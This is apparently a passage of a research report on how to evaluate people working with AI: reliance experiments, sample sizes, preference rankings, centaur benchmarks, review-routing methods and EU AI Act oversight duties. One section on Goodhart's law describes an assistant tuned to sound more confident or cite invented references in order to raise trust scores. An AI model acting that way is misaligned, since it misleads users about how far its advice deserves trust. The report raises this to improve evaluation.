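| Inquiry and deep questions | 23% | 65% |
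| Support at several levels of difficulty | 86% | 27% |
| Writing end-of-course assessments | 75% | 21% |

The three people agreed fairly well with one another about the English-skills label, but the expert thought they used it too narrowly. Liu and colleagues conclude that agreement between people can reflect a shared bias. Alternatively, the expert may have understood some labels more broadly than the three people, who had written the definitions and discussed borderline cases over three rounds of training without the expert.

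Experts disagree about which reading of an interview is better, so one expert's judgment cannot settle the question. In Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, four experts compared human and AI codes for 24 passages from interviews with software engineers, without knowing which were which. They chose the AI codes 58 times out of 95, or 61%, but one expert chose them 20 times out of 23 and another only 10 out of 24. The researchers suspect that the AI codes benefited from their polish. When the experts rated AI codes on eight criteria, they gave the lowest scores for balancing surface and deeper meanings.

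Researchers also disagree about whether AI should do qualitative analysis at all. In the letter *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) speak for 419 researchers from 32 countries, who hold that reflexive analysis requires a human with a point of view. They also object on social and environmental grounds. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, reply that rejecting AI entirely could stop qualitative methods from developing. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of the letter's concerns but thinks they do not justify a complete ban. She would ask instead whether a person or the AI leads the analysis.

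*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* (Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin, 2025) raises a more practical objection. Researchers cannot fully document an analysis done with a commercial model, because they cannot inspect the model and it changes quickly. They also have to look for passages the model missed and labels it got wrong, which can use up the time they hoped to save.

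That is persuasive for 17 interviews, which a researcher should read anyway, but less so for Anthropic's 80,508, which no ordinary team could read. At that scale, people can label a random sample and use it to estimate the model's errors for each category. They should not assume that the errors cancel out. Liu and colleagues cite research by Ashwin and colleagues in which models overused some categories by more than five to one.

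### Who takes part, and what they have to lose

A study with consistent labels can still mislead if its participants, tasks or AI differ from those its conclusions are about. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Twenty used novices, many of them *crowd workers*, who do short paid tasks online. In 45% of the experiments, the task was unrelated to participants' expertise, and seven experiments used a simulated AI.

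Novices may miss errors in advice that a professional would catch. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people without expertise relied more heavily on AI, especially when tasks were complex. An experiment with novices could therefore overestimate how often experienced claims handlers would accept wrong advice. But it also leaves out conditions that might make handlers less careful, such as a backlog of files or months of correct advice from the assistant.

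Crowd workers usually earn more by finishing quickly, and the effect of rushing depends on the study's design. Workers who see the AI's advice from the start can finish fastest by accepting it, which looks like over-reliance, while those who have already given their own answer can finish fastest by keeping it, which looks like under-reliance. Either result may have little to do with what the workers think of AI.

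Low stakes have a similar effect, because people put more effort into checking AI when they have more to lose from a mistake. Raees and Papangelis contrast sending one's boss an unprofessional email with misjudging the mood of a tweet. Small payments, like the ten cents in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, only partly reproduce the consequences of a mistake at work.

Being observed may instead make people more careful. A handler whose screen is being recorded might open files they would normally skip, and anyone who guesses that a study is about AI errors will probably start looking for them. Researchers can hide part of the purpose until the end, as Balepur and colleagues did by not telling students about the comprehension test. They can also compare the experiment with logs from ordinary work. However, observation does not always make people careful, since some of Dissanayake and colleagues'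 participants checked poorly even while the researchers recorded their heart rate and eye movements.

### Planted errors

Researchers often make the AI in a study much less accurate than a real product. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was wrong half the time, and two of the three replies in Zheng and colleagues' experiment contained a deliberate mistake. They do this because an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time would make only one error in 20 decisions on average, which is too few to measure how well a participant catches errors.

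But the error rate can decide whether people seem to improve on the AI. For yes-or-no decisions:

accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × r

Here e is the share of advice that is wrong, a is the share of right advice that a person accepts, and r is the share of wrong advice that they reject. Suppose someone accepts 90% of right advice and rejects 40% of wrong advice.

| Share of advice that is wrong | AI alone | Person with AI |
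|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 5% | 95% | 87.5% |

The person behaves the same way in both rows, but raises the AI's accuracy by 15 points in the first and lowers it by 7.5 in the second. If researchers report a and r separately, readers can estimate the effect for their own system from its error rate. The estimate is approximate because a and r may change with the error rate. Someone who finds a mistake in every other answer has more reason to keep checking than someone who has seen 50 correct answers in a row.

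### When each participant gets a different answer

Experiments usually try to give everyone in a group the same experience. Generative AI makes this difficult because its output can vary even when the input doesn't. Liu and colleagues reduced randomness as far as the model providers allowed and had four models label the same messages twice. The two sets of labels matched exactly for 71% to 99% of messages, depending on the model.

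In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) looked for problems in four of their own laboratory studies, two of voice assistants for cars and two of image generators for designers. They identified five challenges and wrote a guideline for each.

| Challenge | What happened | What the guideline recommends |
|---|---|---|
| People fall back on familiar ways of using a system | Some designers typed prompts when they could have sketched | Ask about people's previous experience, and let them practise before the test |
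| Realistic prototypes are harder to control | Working systems produced delays and unexpected answers | Match the prototype to the purpose of the study, and have backup outputs ready |
| People cannot tell whether the system understood them | Some drivers repeated commands during delays | Display what the system heard or saw, and ask people afterwards what they expected |
| Usability scores reflect the model's faults | Invented answers and delays affected ratings of a car assistant | Add questions about trust and intent, and interview people about their ratings |
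| Researchers cannot tell whether the interface or the model caused a problem | An irrelevant image could result from the sketching tool or from the model | Test in advance, adapt when the system fails and label failures in the logs |

The usability scores came from standard questionnaires designed for systems that behave consistently. In one car study, interviews showed that low scores often had more to do with invented answers and delays than with the interface design. The researchers therefore separated sessions in which the assistant had invented something from the rest.

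This helps a designer decide whether to change the buttons or the model. But a driver experiences both together, so a low score may be a valid measure of the product. Leaving out the bad sessions could also make the product look better than it is, particularly if the assistant makes up more information for people whose speech it has trouble recognizing.

Researchers can avoid the variation by showing everyone the same saved answers, as Marcoccia and colleagues did in most of their experiments. Participants then cannot ask follow-up questions or mislead the AI by describing their situation poorly. Such poor descriptions were a major cause of failure in Bean and colleagues' study. Saved answers are therefore more suitable for studying how people judge advice than how they obtain it.

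Park and colleagues' guidelines are sensible, but they come from one team's reflections on its own work. Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow them produce more accurate results.

A model may also change before the results of a study are published. Marston and colleagues ran all their tests within three days to reduce the chance that a provider would update a model partway through. Studies with people usually take much longer to run and publish, so their findings about a model's accuracy may already be out of date when they appear. Findings about people, such as which symptoms they forget to mention, may last longer.

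### How many people are enough?

The right number of interviews depends on what they are for. The formula for hearing about a problem at least once can be turned round to give the number needed for a chosen probability P:

n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

Researchers need 29 interviews for a 95% chance of hearing about a problem that affects one user in ten, and 299 for a problem that affects one in a hundred. These figures rely on the formula's earlier assumptions, so the real numbers are often higher.

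Many researchers instead keep interviewing until no new themes appear, a point called *saturation*. *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding* reports that Braun and Clarke consider saturation unsuited to reflexive analysis. That fits their view that themes come partly from the researcher, who could always find something new in the same interviews.

Experiments usually need far more people. A common rule of thumb for comparing the rates of some behaviour in two groups is:

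n per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average rate and d is the difference between the groups. This sample size gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. Researchers need about 96 people in each group to detect a drop in over-reliance from 50% to 30%, and about 396 to detect a drop from 50% to 40%. The experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had 309 participants on average. With two groups and one decision per person, an experiment of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more.

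Most experiments ask each person for several decisions, which helps less than one might expect because a cautious person tends to be cautious every time. If the correlation between one person's decisions is ρ, then m decisions are worth:

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, 20 decisions from one person provide about as much information as three decisions from three different people.

More participants cannot make up for too few tasks. Bean and colleagues tested chatbot users on ten illnesses, and recruiting another thousand people would not have shown how users would do with other illnesses.

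### What researchers can repair

*Preregistration* means publishing the main predictions, measures and rules for excluding data before collecting any. It is especially useful in research on reliance because the same data can give very different results. Priya's over-reliance rate was 70%, 50% or 14%, depending on the formula, so a team that chose the formula after seeing the results could pick the one that favoured its design. Running many comparisons creates a similar temptation, because with 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Preregistration does not fix an invalid measure or unsuitable participants, and it fits poorly with interviews that are meant to change direction as researchers learn more.

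Logs let another team score the AI's answers again or check whether one group happened to get worse advice. Park and colleagues recommend recording prompts, outputs and delays, and marking events such as a delay of more than three seconds or an invented answer. The exact model version and the date are also essential. Conversations may contain private information, though, so researchers cannot always publish them in full.

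*Replication*, or repeating a study, is the best protection against a chance result, but the original model may no longer be available. Another team can show saved answers to new participants, but if the original participants talked to a live system, the team needs the model itself. Researchers can prepare for this by using an *open-weight* model, which they can download and keep. This need not mean much worse performance. In Marston and colleagues' test, the best open-weight configuration scored 0.899 against the human answers, close to the best commercial model's 0.922.

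Repeating a study with a newer model tests whether the original result depended on the model. If people using a current chatbot still left out the location of their pain, the problem would probably lie in how patients describe symptoms. If they gave a full description because the chatbot asked for it, Bean and colleagues' result would mainly be a finding about the chatbots of 2024. A team could distinguish these explanations by running the old and new models side by side and randomly assigning people to them, without worrying that the participants had changed as well.

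## Can evaluation with users be standardised?

Suppose Priya's employer wants to replace its assistant, and two suppliers send it results from their own user studies. One reports that 85% of users trust its product, and the other reports an over-reliance rate of 14%. The company cannot compare these figures. Even two over-reliance rates might not be comparable, because researchers calculate them in different ways.

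A standard test would make the comparison possible. But a test designed for every insurer could leave out what matters most at this one, such as whether its handlers can judge a summary of a medical report.

### Comparison or context

If every supplier used the same tasks, scoring and kinds of participants, buyers could compare products, regulators could set a minimum and researchers could track progress from year to year. Suppliers could no longer pick whichever measure made their product look best. Local studies rarely allow any of this. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, want much more research on everyday use but point out that usability tests and pilot projects seldom organise their findings in a shared way. It is therefore hard to find out whether a problem reported at one site occurs at others.

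Published scores also influence what developers build. Kulveit and colleagues argue that benchmarks reward confident, definitive answers from systems working alone, so developers have little reason to make a system that asks good questions or admits uncertainty. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI more accurate can leave people worse off if its mistakes become harder to predict.

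The best argument for local studies is that people use the same system in very different ways. Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models*, compares AI with medicine, where researchers test a drug for a specific illness, dose and type of patient instead of declaring it safe in general. Schwartz and Waters similarly argue that a manager who reads about an "11% hallucination rate" still doesn't know which tasks it covers, or whether users noticed the errors or passed them on.

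But the drug comparison also supports some standardisation. Trials of different drugs can follow the same rules for assigning patients, counting side effects and reporting results. Similarly, evaluators could agree on a procedure and let each organisation choose the tasks.

Cost and delay are problems for both local and standard studies. A local study can be small, but every organisation has to pay for its own. A large standard study spreads the cost, but a developer may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest shared testing platforms and recruitment services like those that find patients for clinical trials. These would make studies cheaper and somewhat faster, though participants would still need time to do the tasks.

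### When a measure becomes a target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Trust and satisfaction are especially vulnerable to this. A supplier could raise its trust score by making its assistant sound more confident or add more references. In Li and Aral's experiment, adding references raised people's trust even when the references were invented. Such changes would raise the published score while making users worse at judging the assistant.

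A higher trust score is better only if the system deserves that trust, whereas a higher accuracy score is better whenever the test is sound. Publishing two figures together would be safer than publishing a trust score alone: the share of correct advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. If an assistant only sounds more confident, the first figure will tend to rise and the second to fall. Suppliers could still tune their products to the test cases, so evaluators would have to replace the cases regularly.

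Developers face the same risk when they train a system on signals from its users. Kulveit and colleagues warn that developers first need evidence that a signal measures what they think it does. Microsoft's team lacked that evidence when it tried to lengthen people's sessions. The sessions turned out to be long because users were confused.

### How votes become a ranking

Preference votes are a compromise between benchmarks and user studies. On public sites such as Chatbot Arena, a person types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. People choose what to ask, but everyone votes in the same way, so the results are easy to combine.

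Many rankings use a version of the Elo system, which comes from chess. Each model has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one model will beat the other:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is model A's rating minus model B's, and P is the chance that a voter prefers A. If A is 100 points ahead, P is 64%. After each vote, A's rating changes by:

change = K × (result − P)

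The result is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and K sets how fast ratings change. With K at 32, A gains about 12 points if it wins as expected but loses about 20 if B wins, and B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?* describes paid raters comparing answers for helpfulness and truthfulness. The researchers recalculated the ratings from many random samples of the votes, which shows how much a rating could have varied by chance.

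A single ranking hides disagreement between groups of voters. Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies, found that age accounted for more disagreement about models than any other characteristic it examined. Suppose 70% of younger people prefer model A and 70% of older people prefer model B. With equal numbers of each, the models tie, even though each group has a clear preference. If four in five voters are young, A wins 62% of the votes and leads by about 85 rating points, although neither model has changed.

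Votes also record only which answer people preferred. That answer may be persuasive but wrong, and votes don't measure whether people could have used the right one.

Satisfaction surveys cover more of the experience, including speed, price and design. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people about seven chatbots in late 2025. The satisfaction ratings come from the 237 respondents in the second wave, because the researchers added two of the chatbots partway through.

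| | People who rated it | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | Share extremely satisfied minus share dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 11.1 points |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 8.6 points |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 12.5 points |

The three averages are statistically tied, but this doesn't prove people liked the chatbots equally. With so few ratings, the true gap between Claude and DeepSeek could be up to about 0.4 points in either direction. The order also depends on the formula, since DeepSeek comes first in the last column.

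Ratings varied much more with people's history than with the product. Those who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, while those who had tried another chatbot first rated it 2.82. Some of the second group may have moved to ChatGPT for a particular job without liking it much, and people who disliked it from the start may have stopped using it before they could rate it. Overall satisfaction scores also did not show differences between tasks. For technical work, users rated Claude at 4.00 and Gemini at 3.19.

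Respondents came mostly from online technology communities and professional networks, and about four in five used AI daily. The survey therefore does not represent the general public well, and its results are more useful for learning why people choose a product than for ranking products.

### Scoring people and AI together

A more ambitious idea is to put a person inside the benchmark. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call this a *centaur evaluation*, after the creature that is half human and half horse. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a page about the project, explains that evaluators must specify who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. They must also set limits on computing and human time:

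Y = f(K, L)

In Y = f(K, L), Y is the score, K is the amount of text the model may process and L is the number of minutes the person may spend. (This K is not the K in the Elo formula.) Priya got 62 claims right alone (f(0, L)), the assistant got 80 right alone (f(K, 0)), and together they got 77 right (f(K, L)). If another 100 minutes raised the joint score to 82, each extra minute would add an average of 0.05 correct claims.

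The formula also shows that one ranking may not be enough, because one model might be best for a person with a minute to spare and another for a person with an hour. The choice of participants matters just as much. The Stanford proposal allows suppliers to draw participants from a common pool or bring their own, who could be experts trained on the product, and results from the two groups would not be comparable.

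Kulveit and colleagues want different measures for different kinds of work. For an assistant that drafts documents, evaluators might measure how easily people can revise the drafts; for one that advises on decisions, how often people are right to override it. The paper's proposed first benchmark would use real software problems, which people and AI would tackle separately, together in real time, or in turns. Participants would also do some work without AI before and after, to test whether they had learned anything or lost skills.

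Unlike either proposal, *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) has produced results of its own. Forty-five students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents each did two programming tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, with an hour for each task. They solved 17 of 90 tasks (19%) alone and 28 of 90 (31%) with Copilot. The main model, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 3 of 450 (0.7%) without a person.

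The choice of tasks made this apparently strong synergy likely. The researchers kept a type of task only if a widely used model solved at most 5% of its test versions and several other models solved at most 10%. They also added repetitive work that a person would struggle to finish by hand. The comparison with the AI alone is therefore weak evidence of how often people improve on an AI in ordinary programming. The gain over people alone is more informative, though the tasks favoured AI assistance there too.

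The selection rule also means the benchmark will go out of date quickly. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a task that needs a person today may not need one later. They tested models available in July 2025, and current agents might well solve many of the tasks alone. Replacing those tasks would keep the benchmark useful but make it harder to compare results from different years.

A cheaper approach is to standardise what the person does. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 322 real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Experts graded each attempt against a list of 5 to 20 requirements and explained what was wrong, and the agents could then retry the jobs they had failed. One round of feedback raised the share of completed jobs from 40% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 20% to 32% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 20% to 34% for GPT-5.

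The researchers did not compare this with a second attempt without feedback, so part of the gain may have come from trying again. The experts also graded the second attempt against the same list they had used for their comments, whereas a real client may not know exactly what is missing.

Yi and colleagues also offer a useful way to decide when human help is worth paying for:

break-even value of a job = extra cost / increase in the chance of success

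Feedback raised Claude's chance of success by 11.5 percentage points. If that feedback cost $10, it would pay for itself on jobs worth more than about $87 ($10 divided by 0.115). An organisation can do the same calculation with its own costs, even if Upwork's figures do not apply to it.

### Consistency and the cost of human review

Developers can also make benchmarks more relevant to users without recruiting any, for example by testing consistency. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points to τ-bench, which also measures whether an agent succeeds on every one of several tries at the same task. An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent tries would succeed on five in a row only 59% of the time. The 59% figure is more useful to someone who gives an assistant similar tasks every day and needs it to work every time.

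It still doesn't show how much checking the assistant would need. Chatrath and colleagues address this with READY, a testing method from the company Scale AI. An organisation sets a target, such as 76% of cases handled correctly. READY then looks for the cheapest rule that meets the target by sending some cases to a human reviewer.

The researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether a patient's kidneys had been injured after a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. READY accepted answers above a chosen confidence level and sent the rest for review. The researchers chose that level using half the cases and tested it on the other half. The table below compares two systems that a benchmark would rank as almost equal. Its third row is calculated from the study's other figures.

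| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a reviewer | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Correct among answers accepted without review | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated share correct overall | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would still meet the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence was a less reliable indicator of which answers were wrong. Both systems' overall estimates exceed 76% because Chatrath and colleagues required strong evidence that the true figure was at least 76%.

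For Claude Sonnet 5, the overall result comes from:

share correct = (0.704 × 0.84) + (0.296 × 0.90) = 0.86

The 0.90 is the weak point because it is the researchers' assumption about how often reviewers would be right, and no clinician reviewed these cases. The cases on which an AI is least confident may also be harder than average for people, and reviewers who see its answer may accept its mistakes. READY therefore measures how many cases people would have to review, but not how long they would take or how well they would do it. Before relying on GPT-5.4, an organisation could check whether its own reviewers are right more than 80.5% of the time on the cases they would receive, which is the threshold in the last row of the table.

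Comparing systems at one target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence predicted its mistakes better than MiniMax's did. Yet Qwen needed review for 62% of cases and MiniMax for 34%, because the confidence levels available for Qwen either fell well short of the target or overshot it. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

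### Comparable evidence from everyday use

None of these tests follows people through their ordinary work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to get closer to this with ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme it launched in 2024. ARIA combines tests of the model, attempts by people to make it misbehave, and field tests in which people use it as they normally would. Evaluators can see whether a weakness that appears under attack also appears in normal use. A pilot used harmless tasks, such as discussing television series without giving away the plot. The pilot mainly tested the method, and buyers could not use it to choose a product.

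Schwartz, who led ARIA at its launch, and Waters now propose a shared service called FRAME (Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation). Large panels of people would work through realistic tasks and report where they changed the AI's output, worked around it or gave up. Automated scripts would run the same tasks so evaluators could see what real users added. FRAME would publish six sets of indicators covering who uses a system, how they use it, how well it works for different groups, early signs of harm, value to organisations and longer-term effects on society.

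FRAME has no published results, and Schwartz and Waters have not yet settled its formulas. The tasks would take place in a recreated setting, to protect participants and companies' data. A recreated claims office, like a laboratory experiment, might leave out the pressures that make handlers less careful.

The table compares what each proposal would make the same for everyone with what it would leave to the evaluator.

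| Proposal | What it standardises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur evaluations | The parts of a test that evaluators must specify, and comparisons with people alone and AI alone | The tasks, the participants and how much time they get |
| Kulveit and colleagues' joint benchmarks | A list of measures for results, effects on people and quality of cooperation | Which measures count most for a given kind of work |
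| CentaurEval | Programming tasks, software and scoring | Whether the results apply to other work or to newer models |
| UpBench | Graded jobs and rounds of expert feedback | Whether a client would accept the work |
| READY | A procedure for choosing and testing a rule for human review | The target, what counts as success and how well reviewers perform |
| ARIA | Three kinds of testing, including field tests | How far findings apply to a particular workplace |
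| FRAME | Shared tasks, panels and groups of indicators | The exact formulas, and which indicators each sector needs |

The proposals that leave the tasks to each organisation are easier to adapt, but two organisations that follow the same procedure may produce scores that cannot be compared. The organisations can still compare whether each study included the right baselines, tested its conclusions on new cases and reported how much human time it took.

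### Defining what to measure

Evaluators need to agree on what to measure before they choose between these designs. CentaurEval tests whether a person and an AI can solve a problem together, UpBench tests whether an AI can use an expert's criticism, and READY measures how many cases people would have to review. All three could count as "human-AI collaboration", but an AI might do well on one and badly on another.

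Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often make the mistake of going straight from a broad idea to a test without first defining the idea explicitly. In an earlier version of the argument, they give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both relied on online workers who had only a general description of stereotyping and had to fill in the rest themselves. Different workers may have had contradictory ideas of what counted as stereotyping, so it is hard to know what a model's score means.

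As with trust, their remedy is to define the concept explicitly before choosing an instrument to measure it. For a broad concept such as "good oversight", researchers would also have to break the definition into observable parts and check that the instrument is valid for each. A supplier, a claims handler and a customer may still want different things from oversight, but they can debate this before one view is built into a score and mistaken for fact.

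### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has made this a practical problem. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

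High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, and assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance. An assistant that only recommends whether to pay motor claims would probably fall outside the Act's list. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

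The Act sets no test of an overseer's understanding and no pass mark, and as of December 2026 there seems to be no generally accepted test. A supplier could cite a manual, a training course or a survey in which users say they understand the system, but none of these would be good evidence of understanding, since people can feel they understand a system without being able to predict its mistakes.

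Evaluators might use Wallach and colleagues' approach to build a better test. One possible version, described below, combines methods that researchers have already tried separately.

| What the Act requires | A possible test | What evaluators would still need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the system can and cannot do | Overseers predict its answers to new cases, half of which it gets wrong | Whether people who score well also catch more mistakes at work |
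| Interpreting its output correctly | Overseers explain what a recommendation means and what it leaves out | Whether two scorers give the same marks |
| Staying aware of over-reliance | Overseers decide cases that include wrong advice | Whether they are as careful when nobody is testing them |
| Being able to override or stop it | Overseers practise doing so, and researchers observe them at work | Whether they have enough time, and whether managers support them |

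Regulators could standardise the procedure, including the share of cases that contain mistakes and how to calculate each score. The cases would have to come from the use being evaluated, because someone who can spot a bad credit decision may not be able to spot a bad medical one. Regulators would also have to decide how many mistakes an overseer can be allowed to miss, based on how much harm a missed mistake would do.
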